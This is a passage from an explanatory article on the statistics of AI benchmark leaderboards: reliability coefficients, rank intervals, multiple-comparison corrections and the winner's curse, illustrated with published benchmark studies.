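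These estimates are imprecise when the group is small. With ten closely matched models and normally distributed scores, an observed spread of 2.2 points is compatible with a skill spread anywhere from zero to about 3.5 points. The break-even count could be as low as 150 items, or the models could be equally skilled. By this calculation, ten equally good models would show a spread of at least 2.2 points about 24% of the time. A sports league has the same problem, but analysts can pool data from many seasons.

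The estimate of skill variance also depends on how the analyst picks the group. Taking every model that scored between 73% and 77% guarantees a small observed spread. If the scores are evenly distributed over that range, their standard deviation is about 1.2 points, which is less than the 1.9 points expected from luck, so the estimated skill variance is negative. The analyst should pick a group of rivals on other grounds, such as price, release date or results on a different benchmark.

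No published study appears to apply Tango's method by name to AI leaderboards, but several use related ideas. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares the spread of different models' scores on a benchmark with the variability of a model's score during training. In tests with 465 models and 30 benchmarks, the higher the ratio of spread to variability, the more likely a ranking of small models was to hold for large ones. This variability comes from changes in the model during training, not from the choice of items, so it differs from the luck variance in Tango's method.

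*Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) uses methods from the same family as shrinkage to analyze LMArena data on 298 pairs of models, each compared at least 100 times. LMArena is a website where people choose between two models' answers. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes regression to the mean on leaderboards. Among equally good models, the scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. The paper corrects for this by resampling the results, without first dividing the variance into skill and luck.

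### How a leaderboard differs from a league

The largest difference from baseball is that the models all face the same items, so they share part of their luck. This shared luck adds nothing to the spread between models, so the formula subtracts too much luck and underestimates the spread in skill.

Wang's rule for paired comparisons gives a sense of the error's size. Under this rule, the gap between two models with similar scores has about half the variance that independent luck would give. The standard deviation of the luck separating the close rivals then falls from 1.9 points to 1.4. Their estimated skill spread rises from 1.0 to 1.7 points, skill's share of the variance rises from 23% to 61%, and the break-even count falls from 1,700 items to about 320. The chance that ten equally good models would show so wide a spread falls from 24% to under 1%. The simple sports formula can therefore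 be badly wrong for close rivals, underestimating real differences in skill.

A second difference is that many leaderboard entries are versions of the same base model with further training, and they tend to fail the same items. This makes their luck even more alike, so the formula again overstates luck and understates skill in comparisons among them. Near-copies also distort the observed spread. If ten unrelated models have a skill spread of 5 points and developers add 20 near-copies of one average model, the spread across all 30 entries drops to 2.9 points, although the original ten differ as much as before. Copies usually reduce the spread, but they can increase it if they cluster at both ends of the table. They also make the estimate less certain than the number of entries suggests, because entries from the same family are not independent, and the 30 entries in this example come from only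 11 families.

The set of models on a leaderboard also changes from month to month, while a sports league keeps the same teams for a season. FanGraphs' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* looks at changes in the players themselves, using a simulated group of 11 baseball hitters whose talent drifted a little each day. The break-even count rose from about 800 turns at bat to about 850 when the aim was to estimate talent over the next 100 days. Players at the extremes tended to drift back towards the middle, which narrowed the spread of their average talent. A released model with fixed parameters does not drift like this, although a company can update the model without changing its name.

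Changes in the group's membership matter more. New models arrive and old ones often stay on the list, which widens the spread and makes the benchmark look better at separating current models than it is. If 20 current models have a skill spread of 1 point and 20 older ones have the same spread but average 10 points lower, the skill spread of the whole list is 5.1 points. That is very close to the wide field in the table above, so an analyst would conclude that 500 items are plenty. But someone choosing among the 20 current models would be comparing close rivals. The estimate has to be redone whenever the set of models being compared changes.

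Finally, developers can decide which models to enter and which results to publish, whereas a baseball team can't withhold a bad season. Fantasy sports, in which people assemble imaginary teams of real athletes, have a similar problem. *Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that players on the fantasy site FanDuel, which partly funded the work, were more likely to quit after a run of losses. Players with only a few games therefore looked worse than they were. The paper corrected for this by dropping every player's last five games.

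On a leaderboard the bias is likely to run the other way, since a developer can keep trying until a result looks good. Suppose a developer makes five equally good versions of a model, tests them all on the 500 items and enters only the best. If luck gives their scores a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the entry will score about 1.6 points too high on average. If every developer does this, all the scores are inflated by a similar amount, and shrinking them towards the group's average doesn't correct this. Luck also varies less in the best of five tries than in a single try, so the formula subtracts too much and understates the spread in skill. But if some developers try five versions and others only one, the formula counts the difference in effort as a difference in skill, which overstates the spread. Whether the formula overstates or understates the spread overall depends on how unequal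 the efforts are, which public leaderboards seldom show.

The method counts any variation that the luck formula leaves out as skill. Gelman makes this point about basketball, where it is debatable whether home advantage, or a game plan devised for one opponent, is skill or luck. On a leaderboard, the "skill" may include differences in prompts, tools and time limits if developers ran their own tests. It also includes any luck that the formula underestimates. For example, if items that share a source give a design effect of 2, the luck variance doubles, and the skill spread of the close rivals falls from the corrected 1.7 points back to 1.0.

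## Reliability: how well a benchmark separates a group of models

Examiners ranked students by test scores long before anyone ranked AI models, and had worked out most of the statistics by the middle of the twentieth century. Their central measure, reliability, is skill variance divided by observed variance, which is the same quantity as the skill share in sport.

Test theorists also define reliability as the correlation between a group of models' scores on two parallel benchmarks, which have the same number and kind of items but no items in common. Each model has the same true score on both, and its luck on one is unrelated to its luck on the other. The covariance between the two sets of scores therefore equals the skill variance, and dividing it by the observed variance gives the correlation. If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 for a group of models, their scores on it should correlate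 at about 0.9 with their scores on a parallel version.

Developers rarely write two versions, but a tester can split one benchmark into random halves and correlate the scores. This gives the reliability of a benchmark half as long. In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a correction. Making a test k times as long leaves the skill variance unchanged and divides the luck variance by k, so a reliability of R becomes

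R / (R + (1 − R)/k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If two halves of a test correlate at r, the whole test has a reliability of 2r/(1 + r). *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this formula to measurements of how much irrelevant text changes a model's accuracy on each question. On MMLU-Pro, the lowest correlation between half-sets of trials was 0.60, which gives a reliability of 0.75 for the full set. Under the general form of the formula, raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 takes 2.25 times as many items, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes about 2.1 times as many again.

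### The Kuder–Richardson formulas

A split-half correlation depends on which items land in which half. In 1937, Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson published formulas that need no split. The best known is KR-20, named after its number in their list of equations:

KR-20 = n/(n − 1) × (1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / V)

Here n is the number of items, pᵢ is the share of models that got item i right, and V is the variance of the models' total scores. The sum is the variance the total scores would have if success on each item were unrelated to success on the others. When models that get one item right also tend to get others right, V exceeds this sum and KR-20 increases.

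In an invented example, five models answer eight items once each.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| pᵢ | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
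| pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.44 |

The totals average 5, and their variance is (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/5 = 4. KR-20 is therefore 8/7 × (1 − 1.44/4) = 0.73.

KR-21 is a shortcut that treats all items as equally hard. It replaces each pᵢ with the overall average p̄:

KR-21 = n/(n − 1) × (1 − n p̄(1 − p̄) / V)

This is the sports calculation, where n p̄(1 − p̄) is the variance in a team's wins due to luck. The factor n/(n − 1), which is 1.006 for a 162-game baseball season, corrects for using the average team's luck variance for every team.

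For the five models, p̄ is 0.625 and KR-21 is 8/7 × (1 − 1.875/4) = 0.61. This is lower than the KR-20 of 0.73 because the items differ in difficulty. KR-21 counts failures on a hard item, such as item 8, as bad luck, even though every model faced that item. KR-20 accounts for each item's difficulty, so it attributes less of the variance to luck.

KR-20 is closely related to the paired comparison of two models, because its luck variance is half the squared standard error of the gap between two models, averaged over every pair in the group. On the hypothetical leaderboard of close rivals, the sports formula gave a skill share of 23% and Wang's paired rule gave 61%. The two Kuder–Richardson formulas would differ by about as much on that leaderboard.

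KR-20 requires every model's result on every item, which many leaderboards do not publish. KR-21 requires only the models' total scores and the number of items, so any reader can calculate it. KR-21 never exceeds KR-20, so a high KR-21 means that KR-20 is high too, but a low KR-21 may only mean that the items vary in difficulty.

### Cronbach's alpha and duplicated items

Lee Cronbach's alpha (1951) extends KR-20 to items with partial credit. It replaces pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with the variance of the models' scores on item i, and for right-or-wrong items the two formulas are identical. *Value Portrait* (2025) used it on a test of the values that language models express and got alphas from 0.76 to 0.96, depending on the value measured.

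Both formulas assume that luck on one item is independent of luck on another. Duplicated items break this assumption. If a developer enters each of the eight items twice and the models repeat their answers, the sum of the item variances doubles to 2.88 and the variance of the totals quadruples to 16. KR-20 rises from 0.73 to 0.87, although the copies add no information. By the Spearman–Brown formula, eight new items would raise it only to about 0.84. Items that share a passage or a template have a similar but smaller effect, so alpha is too high for a heavily clustered benchmark. A tester can avoid this by averaging each model's marks within a cluster and treating the averages as the items.

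*SpatiaLab* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, calculates alpha over repeated runs of a single model. A high value means that the same questions are hard for the model on every run. It does not measure how well the benchmark separates one model from another, which is what matters for a leaderboard.

### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory puts all error into a single term. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits it by source, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains in applying it to human and machine markers of language exams. For a simple benchmark, each mark has three parts:

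- The model part is how much better or worse the model is than average.
- The item part is how much easier or harder the item is than average.
- The remainder includes the interaction, meaning that a model does unusually well or badly on this particular item, along with run-to-run variation. One run per item cannot tell these apart.

For each mark in the small table, the tester subtracts the value predicted from the model's average and the item's average. The squared remainders add up to 4.7, and dividing by (5 − 1) × (8 − 1) = 28 gives a remainder variance of 0.168. The five models' scores, as fractions, have a variance of 0.078 when the divisor is 4, one less than the number of models. Part of that variance is luck, so the tester subtracts 0.168/8 and gets a model variance of 0.057. The same steps applied to the eight item averages give an item variance of 0.029.

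| Source | Variance of one mark | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.057 | 23% |
| Item | 0.029 | 11% |
| Interaction and run-to-run variation | 0.168 | 66% |

The generalizability coefficient for ranking models on n shared items is

model variance / (model variance + remainder variance / n)

With eight items it is 0.057/(0.057 + 0.021) = 0.73, the same as KR-20. The formula leaves out item variance because all the models answered the same items. Item variance would matter if the models had answered different items, or if the claim were about a model's absolute score.

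Changing n in the formula gives the projected reliability of a longer or shorter benchmark. The break-even count is 0.168/0.057, or 2.9 items, so a reliability of 0.90 would take nine times that, or 27 items. A real benchmark would need far more, because real models seldom differ as much as one that answers every item correctly and one that answers only a quarter correctly.

With several runs per item, the tester can separate the interaction from the run-to-run variation. For a claim about these exact items, the interaction then counts as skill, because the claim includes a model's success on particular items. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) notes that, for human tests, treating items as a sample instead of as fixed can therefore only lower the coefficient. The theory also covers other sources of error, such as the choice of judge or scaffold. Each has its own count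 in the formula, so adding items does not reduce some of them.

### High reliability with an uncertain leader

*FLAVOURBENCH* (Chen and Hayretci, 2026) tested 27 models on 534 cooking tasks. Each task offers eight ingredients and asks for three, for example to replace a cheese or to go with potatoes. A fixed program scored each task's 56 possible choices from 0 to 100 in advance, so marking needs no judge. The generalizability coefficient was 0.936.

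The break-even count is 534 × (1 − 0.936)/0.936, or about 36.5 tasks. A reliability of 0.90 takes nine times as many, about 329, which is the number Chen and Hayretci report.

| Tasks | Projected reliability |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45 |
| 60 | 0.62 |
| 150 | 0.80 |
| 267 | 0.88 |
| 329 | 0.90 |
| 534 | 0.94 |

The benchmark's 534 tasks came from two separately compiled panels of 267, which allows a check on this projection. The models' scores on the two panels correlated at 0.89, close to the projected 0.88.

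Chen and Hayretci also drew 5,000 random subsets of 270 tasks, about half the benchmark, and compared each subset's ranking of the models with the full benchmark's. The overall order changed little, with a median rank correlation of 0.952, and typically four of the top five models stayed in the top five. However, the leader, Grok 4.6, kept first place in only 46.1% of the subsets.

The two results are compatible because reliability describes the whole table, while the leader's position depends only on the gaps between the top models. Test theorists convert a reliability R into points with the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the observed scores times √(1 − R). The 27 scores have a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the standard error is 3.9 × √0.064, or about 1 point, and the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about 1.4 points.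 That is small compared with the 17.2-point range of the scores, from 47.9 to 65.1. But Grok 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.1 points, and the top five models were all within 1.4 points of one another.

Scores on a random half of a benchmark differ from the full scores about as much as the full scores differ from the true ones. In a half-sized subset, chance typically shifts the gap between Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.4 points in either direction. Grok 4.6 leads by only 0.1 points, so it would stay ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 53% of subsets. Other models overtake it in some of those, so the 46.1% figure is unsurprising.

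A much larger leaderboard also has a stable order overall but an unstable top. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, reanalysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, replacing the average score with an estimate of general ability that controls for several kinds of noise. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Some of that change comes from adjusting for who submitted each model and how they had trained it, rather than from luck in the choice of items.

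A small group of models can have a clear leader. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research, GPT-6-Astra ranked first among five models in 97% of 10,000 random resamples of the problems.

### From reliability to correct order

Reliability is a ratio of variances, but it is easier to interpret as the chance that a benchmark puts two models in the right order. Suppose that true scores and luck both follow normal distributions, and that the two models are picked from the group at random. The benchmark misorders them when the worse model's luck exceeds the better model's by more than the true gap between them.

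To find how often this happens, divide the true gap by its standard deviation and the luck gap by its own, and plot the two as a point on a plane. All directions from the centre are then equally likely. The directions that lead to a wrong order form two opposite slices, each with an angle whose tangent is the luck standard deviation divided by the skill standard deviation. Their share of the full circle is the chance of an error, and the rest simplifies to

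chance of correct order = 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π

| Reliability | Random pairs in the right order | Wrong pairs among 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 218 of 435 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 109 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 64 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 45 |
| 0.95 | 93% | 31 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 14 |

Even a benchmark with a reliability of 0.9 puts one pair of models in ten in the wrong order. These errors are mostly between models with similar true scores, which are often the ones readers want to compare. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how often adjacent models in the true top ten would be misordered on benchmarks that a language model judge marks from 0 to 5. The adjacent models differed by about a hundredth of a point on average, and a single judge put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

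A pair of models can also be in the right order without a significant gap between them. FlavourBench's reliability implies that roughly nine in ten of its 351 pairs are in the right order, but only 101 of the gaps (29%) were significant after correcting for testing so many pairs. For most of the other pairs, the observed order is the best guess but could easily be wrong.

### Reliability belongs to a benchmark and a group

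Skill variance is the numerator of the reliability fraction, so adding weak models can raise a benchmark's reliability even if the items stay the same. FlavourBench's last-placed model, Command R+, dates from 2024 and scored nearly six points below the next-lowest model. It accounts for 39% of the variance in the table. The reliability for smaller groups can be recalculated from the published scores, if luck affects every model's score by about the same amount.

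| Models included | Standard deviation of scores | Reliability | Tasks for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 3.9 points | 0.94 | 329 |
| All but Command R+ | 3.1 points | 0.90 | about 550 |
| Top 16 | 1.4 points | 0.49 | about 5,000 |

The top 16 models answered the same 534 tasks in all three rows, so the evidence about their order is the same in each. The 0.49 is probably too low, because selecting a group by its scores understates the group's variance in skill. But a buyer choosing among the leading models should still expect a reliability much closer to 0.49 than to 0.94.

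Anand found the same effect with judged answers. One set of results covered 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each), ranging from 2024 models to current ones. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, differences between these systems accounted for 4.5% of the variance in individual marks. Among ten current frontier models, this share fell to 2.8%. On items Anand had picked because they separated systems well, it fell from 16.6% to 1.9%. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, had the smallest proportional drop, from 19.2% to 15.7%.

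Educational tests behave the same way. *Development and Validation of a conceptual survey instrument* (2021) describes a thermodynamics test whose KR-20 was 0.61 for students in an algebra-based introductory course, 0.77 for those in a calculus-based course, 0.79 for advanced undergraduates and 0.87 for graduate students. It attributes the higher values partly to less guessing, which lowers the luck variance.

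A test's reliability measured on people does not carry over to models. *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data* (2022) reports KR-20 values of 0.72 and 0.87 for two word-relation tests, based on 61 human participants. If ten language models all scored about 95% on those tests, the reliability for that group could be close to zero.

The standard error of measurement depends much less on which models are in the group. For FlavourBench it is about 1 point with or without Command R+. For a related reason, Anand recommends reporting the minimum detectable difference, which is estimated from thousands of marks, while the skill variance is estimated from only one score per system. In Anand's data, the uncertainty in the minimum detectable difference was about ±7%, but the interval for the skill variance was wider than the estimate itself.

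### What 0.8 and 0.9 were meant for

The usual reliability thresholds come from Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook *Psychometric Theory*. *Value Portrait* cites it for the view that 0.70 is acceptable in research. Nunnally thought 0.70 was enough for the early stages of a study and about 0.80 was enough for basic research, which compares groups or looks for correlations, so individual errors largely average out. For decisions that depend on one person's exact score, such as school admission, he set 0.90 as the minimum and considered 0.95 desirable.

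Choosing one AI model by its score is closer to an admission decision than to a study of groups, so 0.90 is the more relevant threshold. But even with a reliability of 0.90, only about 54% of pairs in a normally distributed group would differ significantly if a tester compared each pair separately at the 5% level. With a reliability of 0.80, about 38% would. Neither threshold was designed to identify the best member of a group.

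The length of human tests can be a misleading guide to benchmark length for similar reasons. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* argues that 60 items are probably enough for a reliable benchmark, since human intelligence tests typically have 15 to 60. But 60 randomly chosen FlavourBench tasks would have a reliability of only 0.62 for the 27 models in that benchmark. Well-chosen items might do better, but no fixed number of items can guarantee a given reliability for every group of models.

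### Published figures for AI benchmarks

Few benchmark developers report reliability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of estimates, covering nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each with 33 to 307 tasks and 13 to 34 models. It counts each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model.

| Benchmark and group | What is ranked | Reliability |
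|---|---|---|
| FlavourBench, 27 models, 534 tasks (Chen and Hayretci) | Models | 0.936 |
| Nine agent benchmarks (Hardy and colleagues) | Models with their scaffolds | 0.935 to 0.994 |
| The same nine benchmarks | Models, whatever the scaffold | 0.148 to 0.841 |
| Arena-Hard, 42 systems, 30 items, one judge (Anand) | Models with their prompts | 0.737 |
| AlpacaEval 2, same design | Models with their prompts | 0.542 |
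| MT-Bench, same design | Models with their prompts | 0.463 |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Hardy and colleagues calculated theirs on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100%. Anand's figures include disagreement among nine possible judges, one deliberately weak and another outdated. They would be higher for a panel of current judges.

The two rows for agent benchmarks come from the same results and differ only in the claim those results are used to support. If a model will be used with the scaffold it was tested in, the scaffold's contribution can count as skill, and all nine benchmarks rank models very reliably. But a claim about which model is better in general has to treat a model's fit with a particular scaffold as error. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the reliability for that claim was 0.148, despite 300 tasks. Hardy and colleagues advise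 estimating reliability separately for each claim, and again whenever the set of competing models changes.

Alpha is high only when the parts of a test rank models in a similar way, so a low coefficient can reflect a test's design rather than a fault. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which tests how well models judge their own knowledge, reports an alpha of 0.56 for five task scores across eight models. Its designers meant the five tasks to measure different things.

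With so few models, the coefficient may also be too uncertain to use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how reliably a handful of models could be ranked for safety across four scaffolds and four benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anywhere from worthless to quite good. Leaving out one benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58.

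## How certain a model's rank is

A model's rank depends on the gaps between it and every other model. A model is third of 20 only if exactly two of the other 19 are better, so placing it third takes 19 comparisons, and ranking all 20 models takes 190. Some of these will come out wrong by chance. Luck also helps decide which model comes first, so the top score is usually too high.

### False findings among many pairs

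Suppose 20 models are equally good and a tester compares all 190 pairs at the 5% significance level. On average, 9.5 pairs will differ significantly by chance. These false findings tend to come in groups, since a model that scores high by chance can seem better than several others. Even so, if the chance errors in the scores are normally distributed, at least one pair will differ significantly about 92% of the time.

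The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.026% for each pair. A gap then has to exceed 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96, which keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. The correction also lowers power. The minimum detectable difference rises from 2.80 standard errors to 4.49, so detecting the same gap takes about 2.6 times as many items.

Holm's procedure gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. It uses each pair's p-value, the probability that two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as the one observed. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/190, the second with 5%/189, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. That pair and all later ones count as not significant.

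The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, allowing some false findings but limiting their expected share of all findings to 5%. The tester finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 5% × k/190, and counts the k pairs with the smallest p-values as real differences. The 100th smallest p-value, for example, can be as high as 2.6%, whereas Holm's procedure would require about 0.05% or less. Benjamini–Hochberg works well for an overview of a leaderboard, where a few wrong pairs among a hundred do little harm, but Holm's procedure is better when a single wrong pair would invalidate the claim, such as the claim that a model is first.

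### Rank intervals and tiers

A rank interval is the range of positions a model could plausibly hold given the items available. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, find it by counting the models that are significantly better or worse, a method the statistician Sture Holm described in 2013. If two of 20 models are significantly better than model C and 11 are significantly worse, C can rank no higher than third and no lower than ninth. The correction for multiple comparisons covers only C's 19 comparisons with the other models and allows half of the 5% error in each direction. The interval contains C's true rank at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds for a model named in advance, but not for one picked because it came first.

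Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to LMArena votes on 45 models, mostly from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval contained only first place. The next seven models had intervals of 2 to 7, 2 to 8 or 4 to 8, so the votes identified the leader but gave very little information about the order of the models behind it.

A simpler approach is to resample the items many times, rank the models each time and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. These intervals can be very unreliable when models are tied. In simulations with exact ties, they contained the true ranks only about 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on counting.

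A tier is a group of models that the benchmark cannot reliably put in order. Some analysts put every model that is not significantly worse than the leader in the top tier. Others group models whose rank intervals share at least one position. Under either rule, two models in the same tier may differ in ability.

### Rank on a new subject

Many leaderboards average results from several separate tests, and a model's rank can change from one test to the next. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore distinguish a model's true rank on a test it has taken from its rank on a new test of the same kind. Their example is MMLU, which covers 57 subjects with at least 100 questions each. They took results for 15 models, set ten subjects aside and used the other 47.

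The method first calculates a rank interval for each model in each subject. To combine a model's 47 intervals into one range, it sorts their best ranks and takes the 12th, then sorts their worst ranks and takes the 36th. If a new subject comes from the same population, the best rank in its interval is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 47, so it is better than the 12th at most 12/48, or 25%, of the time. Likewise, its worst rank is worse than the 36th at most 25% of the time. There is also a 5% risk that the new subject's own interval misses the true rank, so the combined range is only guaranteed to contain the true rank at least 45% of the time. A stronger guarantee requires a wider range.

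The subjects differed greatly in how well they separated the models. High-school macroeconomics divided them into clear groups, while abstract algebra did not separate any of them.

Asking more questions per subject narrows the interval for that subject, but it can't narrow the combined range past a certain point, because some of that range's width comes from real differences between subjects. In one simulation with ten models and 20 tests, going from 10 to 200 items per test cut the average range from 92% of its maximum width to 62%. Tripling the number of tests then reduced it only to 61%.

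Two models can have the same combined range for different reasons. On TabArena, which compares methods for making predictions from tables of data, CatBoost and RealMLP had identical ranges over 51 datasets. CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most of them, while RealMLP's was well established on some, especially those where the value to predict is a number rather than a category, and uncertain on others. For someone choosing between the two, results on datasets similar to their own are more useful than the overall range.

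### Why some leaderboards settle more than others

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software package for comparing many pairs of models and tries it on nine models' MMLU scores, which range from 69.4% to 89.9% on 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction over all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not statistically significant: Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B's lead of 1.0 over Nemotron-4 340B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead of 1.3 over Llama 3 8B.

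These failures depend heavily on the method. Each gap is 2.2 to 2.4 standard errors, so each would be significant if it were the only one tested, and all three would be significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Chandrahas also had no question-by-question results and so could not use a paired test, which would probably have produced fewer failures. By Wang's rule, pairing would cut the standard errors by about 30%, and all three gaps would then be significant under Holm's procedure too.

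The ranking from a much smaller benchmark looks more certain. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, tested nine models on 160 accounting tasks and found that 34 of the 36 pairwise gaps were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The other two gaps were between models next to each other in the ranking, with Muse-Spark-1.1 leading GPT-5.6-Sol by 1.2 points and GLM-5.2 leading Grok-4.5 by 1.9.

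The two results are closer than they sound. All the MMLU failures were between neighbours as well, so 33 of its 36 gaps survived. The puzzle is how 160 tasks did as well as 14,042 questions, and there are several reasons:

- The models were further apart. Scores ran from 24.4% to 56.4%, so neighbours differed by 4.0 points on average, compared with 2.6 on MMLU.
- Each task earned partial credit on about 14 criteria, and each score averaged three runs. The leader's standard error was about 1.9 points. With right-or-wrong marks and one run it would have been 3.9, so this design was worth about four times as many tasks.
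- Pairing reduced the standard error of a gap from about 2.7 points to 2.
- The correction was more lenient. Three gaps of 3.7 or 3.8 points between neighbours, including the leader's, passed narrowly and would probably have failed under Holm's procedure.

The accounting tasks also come from only ten fictional companies, with 16 tasks each, but the test treats the tasks as independent. If tasks from the same company had a correlation of 0.04, as Qiu found for tasks from the same project in SWE-bench Verified, the standard errors would be about a quarter larger, which would probably be enough to overturn the three narrow results.

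The contrast is wider among leaderboards of forecasting models, which predict the future values of data such as sales or electricity use. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, calculated the minimum detectable difference on six of them. GIFT-Eval sorts 128 entries by their average rank over 97 tests, but those tests come from only 28 datasets. Its minimum detectable difference is 6.8 places, while neighbours in its top ten are typically 0.91 places apart. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 48 times as many datasets. BOOM's 2,554 data series were enough to distinguish all nine pairs of neighbours in its top ten, but only five pairs were distinguishable when Sikder and Pillutla grouped the series into 23 domains.

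The ratio of the minimum detectable difference to the median gap between neighbouring models explains much of the contrast between these leaderboards. The ratios for MMLU and APEX-Accounting below are calculated from the published scores and intervals.

| Leaderboard | Units treated as independent | Ratio | Neighbouring pairs told apart | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOOM, top ten | 2,554 series | 0.6 | 9 of 9 | None |
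| MMLU, nine models | 14,042 questions | 0.7 | 5 of 8 | Holm |
| APEX-Accounting, nine models | 160 tasks | 1.4 | 6 of 8 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| GIFT-Eval, top ten | 28 datasets | 7.5 | 0 of 9 | Holm |

MMLU has a better ratio than APEX-Accounting but fewer separated pairs because Holm's procedure is stricter.

When gaps are this small, the scoring rule can also change the order. Suppose A beats B on one dataset and B beats A on another, so both have an average rank of 1.5. A new entry then finishes between them on the first dataset and last on the second. B drops to third on the first dataset, which raises its average rank to 2 and puts A ahead, although nobody has retested either model. Sikder and Pillutla found 43 such reversals among top-ten entries in the update histories of four leaderboards. A rule that averages each entry's own errors avoids this problem. Under that rule, GIFT-Eval's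 leading tier has 17 entries, compared with three under average rank.

### How many raters and sentences steady a ranking

On leaderboards based on human votes, the number of raters matters as well as the number of items. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected over 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems from more than 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages. They then checked how much of this data they needed to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the full leaderboard.

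About 100 raters were enough to rank seven systems, but ranking a set of five took about 200. With 200 raters, ranking five or seven systems took about 1,000 different sentences, and ranking three took about 500.

Five systems need more raters than seven because the target is stricter for the smaller group. Swapping two adjacent systems in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.96 with seven systems and to 0.90 with five, so seven systems can meet the target with one such pair in the wrong order.

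The numbers are also low because most of the systems were far apart. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, the best system led the next by 72 points and the worst trailed by 137. The 95% intervals at 100 to 200 raters were about 20 points wide. The second and third systems were only 5 points apart, and Anand and colleagues treat them as tied even with all the votes. Leaderboards of closely matched systems would need far more raters. The target also measures agreement with a larger sample of the same votes, so a ranking can meet it and still share the full leaderboard's errors.

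### The winner's curse

The top model's score tends to overstate its true score, an effect called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder is often the company that most overestimated the oil in the ground.

*SOTA or Luck?* illustrates the winner's curse with two simulated models whose true scores on 500 tasks are 50.0% and 50.5%. The winner's measured score averaged 51.5%, but its true score averaged 50.3%, an inflation of 1.2 points. The worse model won 43% of the time. When the true gap was 10 points, the better model almost always won and the inflation was less than 0.01 points.

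The winner's curse is therefore worst among models of similar ability, and it grows with the number of such models. If the models' sampling errors are independent, the higher scorer of two equally good models scores on average about 0.6 standard errors above its true score. With 20 equally good models, the highest scorer averages about 1.9 standard errors above its true score.

The paper estimates the inflation at every position with a variant of the bootstrap:

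1. Put the results in a table with one row per task and one column per model. SWE-bench Verified, as it stood in February 2026, gives 500 rows and 173 columns.
2. Draw m of the N rows at random, allowing repeats. The default m is N to the power of 0.9, which is 268 rows out of 500. Each row contains every model's result, so the models still face the same tasks.
3. Score and rank all the models on the drawn rows.
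4. For each position, take the model that now holds it and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn rows.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences at each position.
6. Multiply each average by √(m/N), here 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks contain more luck than scores on 500. Subtract the result from the published score at that position.

Scores on the full benchmark substitute for the unknown true scores, so the fourth step measures how much a model's score gains from being sorted into a position. The adjustment applies to whichever model holds that position and does not estimate how lucky a particular model was.

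An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 rows, as many as the full dataset has. The published scores already contain luck, and in a draw of that size, small lucky leads count as real differences. Drawing fewer rows adds enough random variation to outweigh those leads, so nearly tied models swap ranks more often.

The same draws show how often each model takes each position. Cutting off the lowest and highest 10% of a model's ranks gives an 80% rank interval. The method forms tiers by starting with the first model and adding the next as long as all the intervals in the tier share a position. When they no longer do, it starts a new tier.

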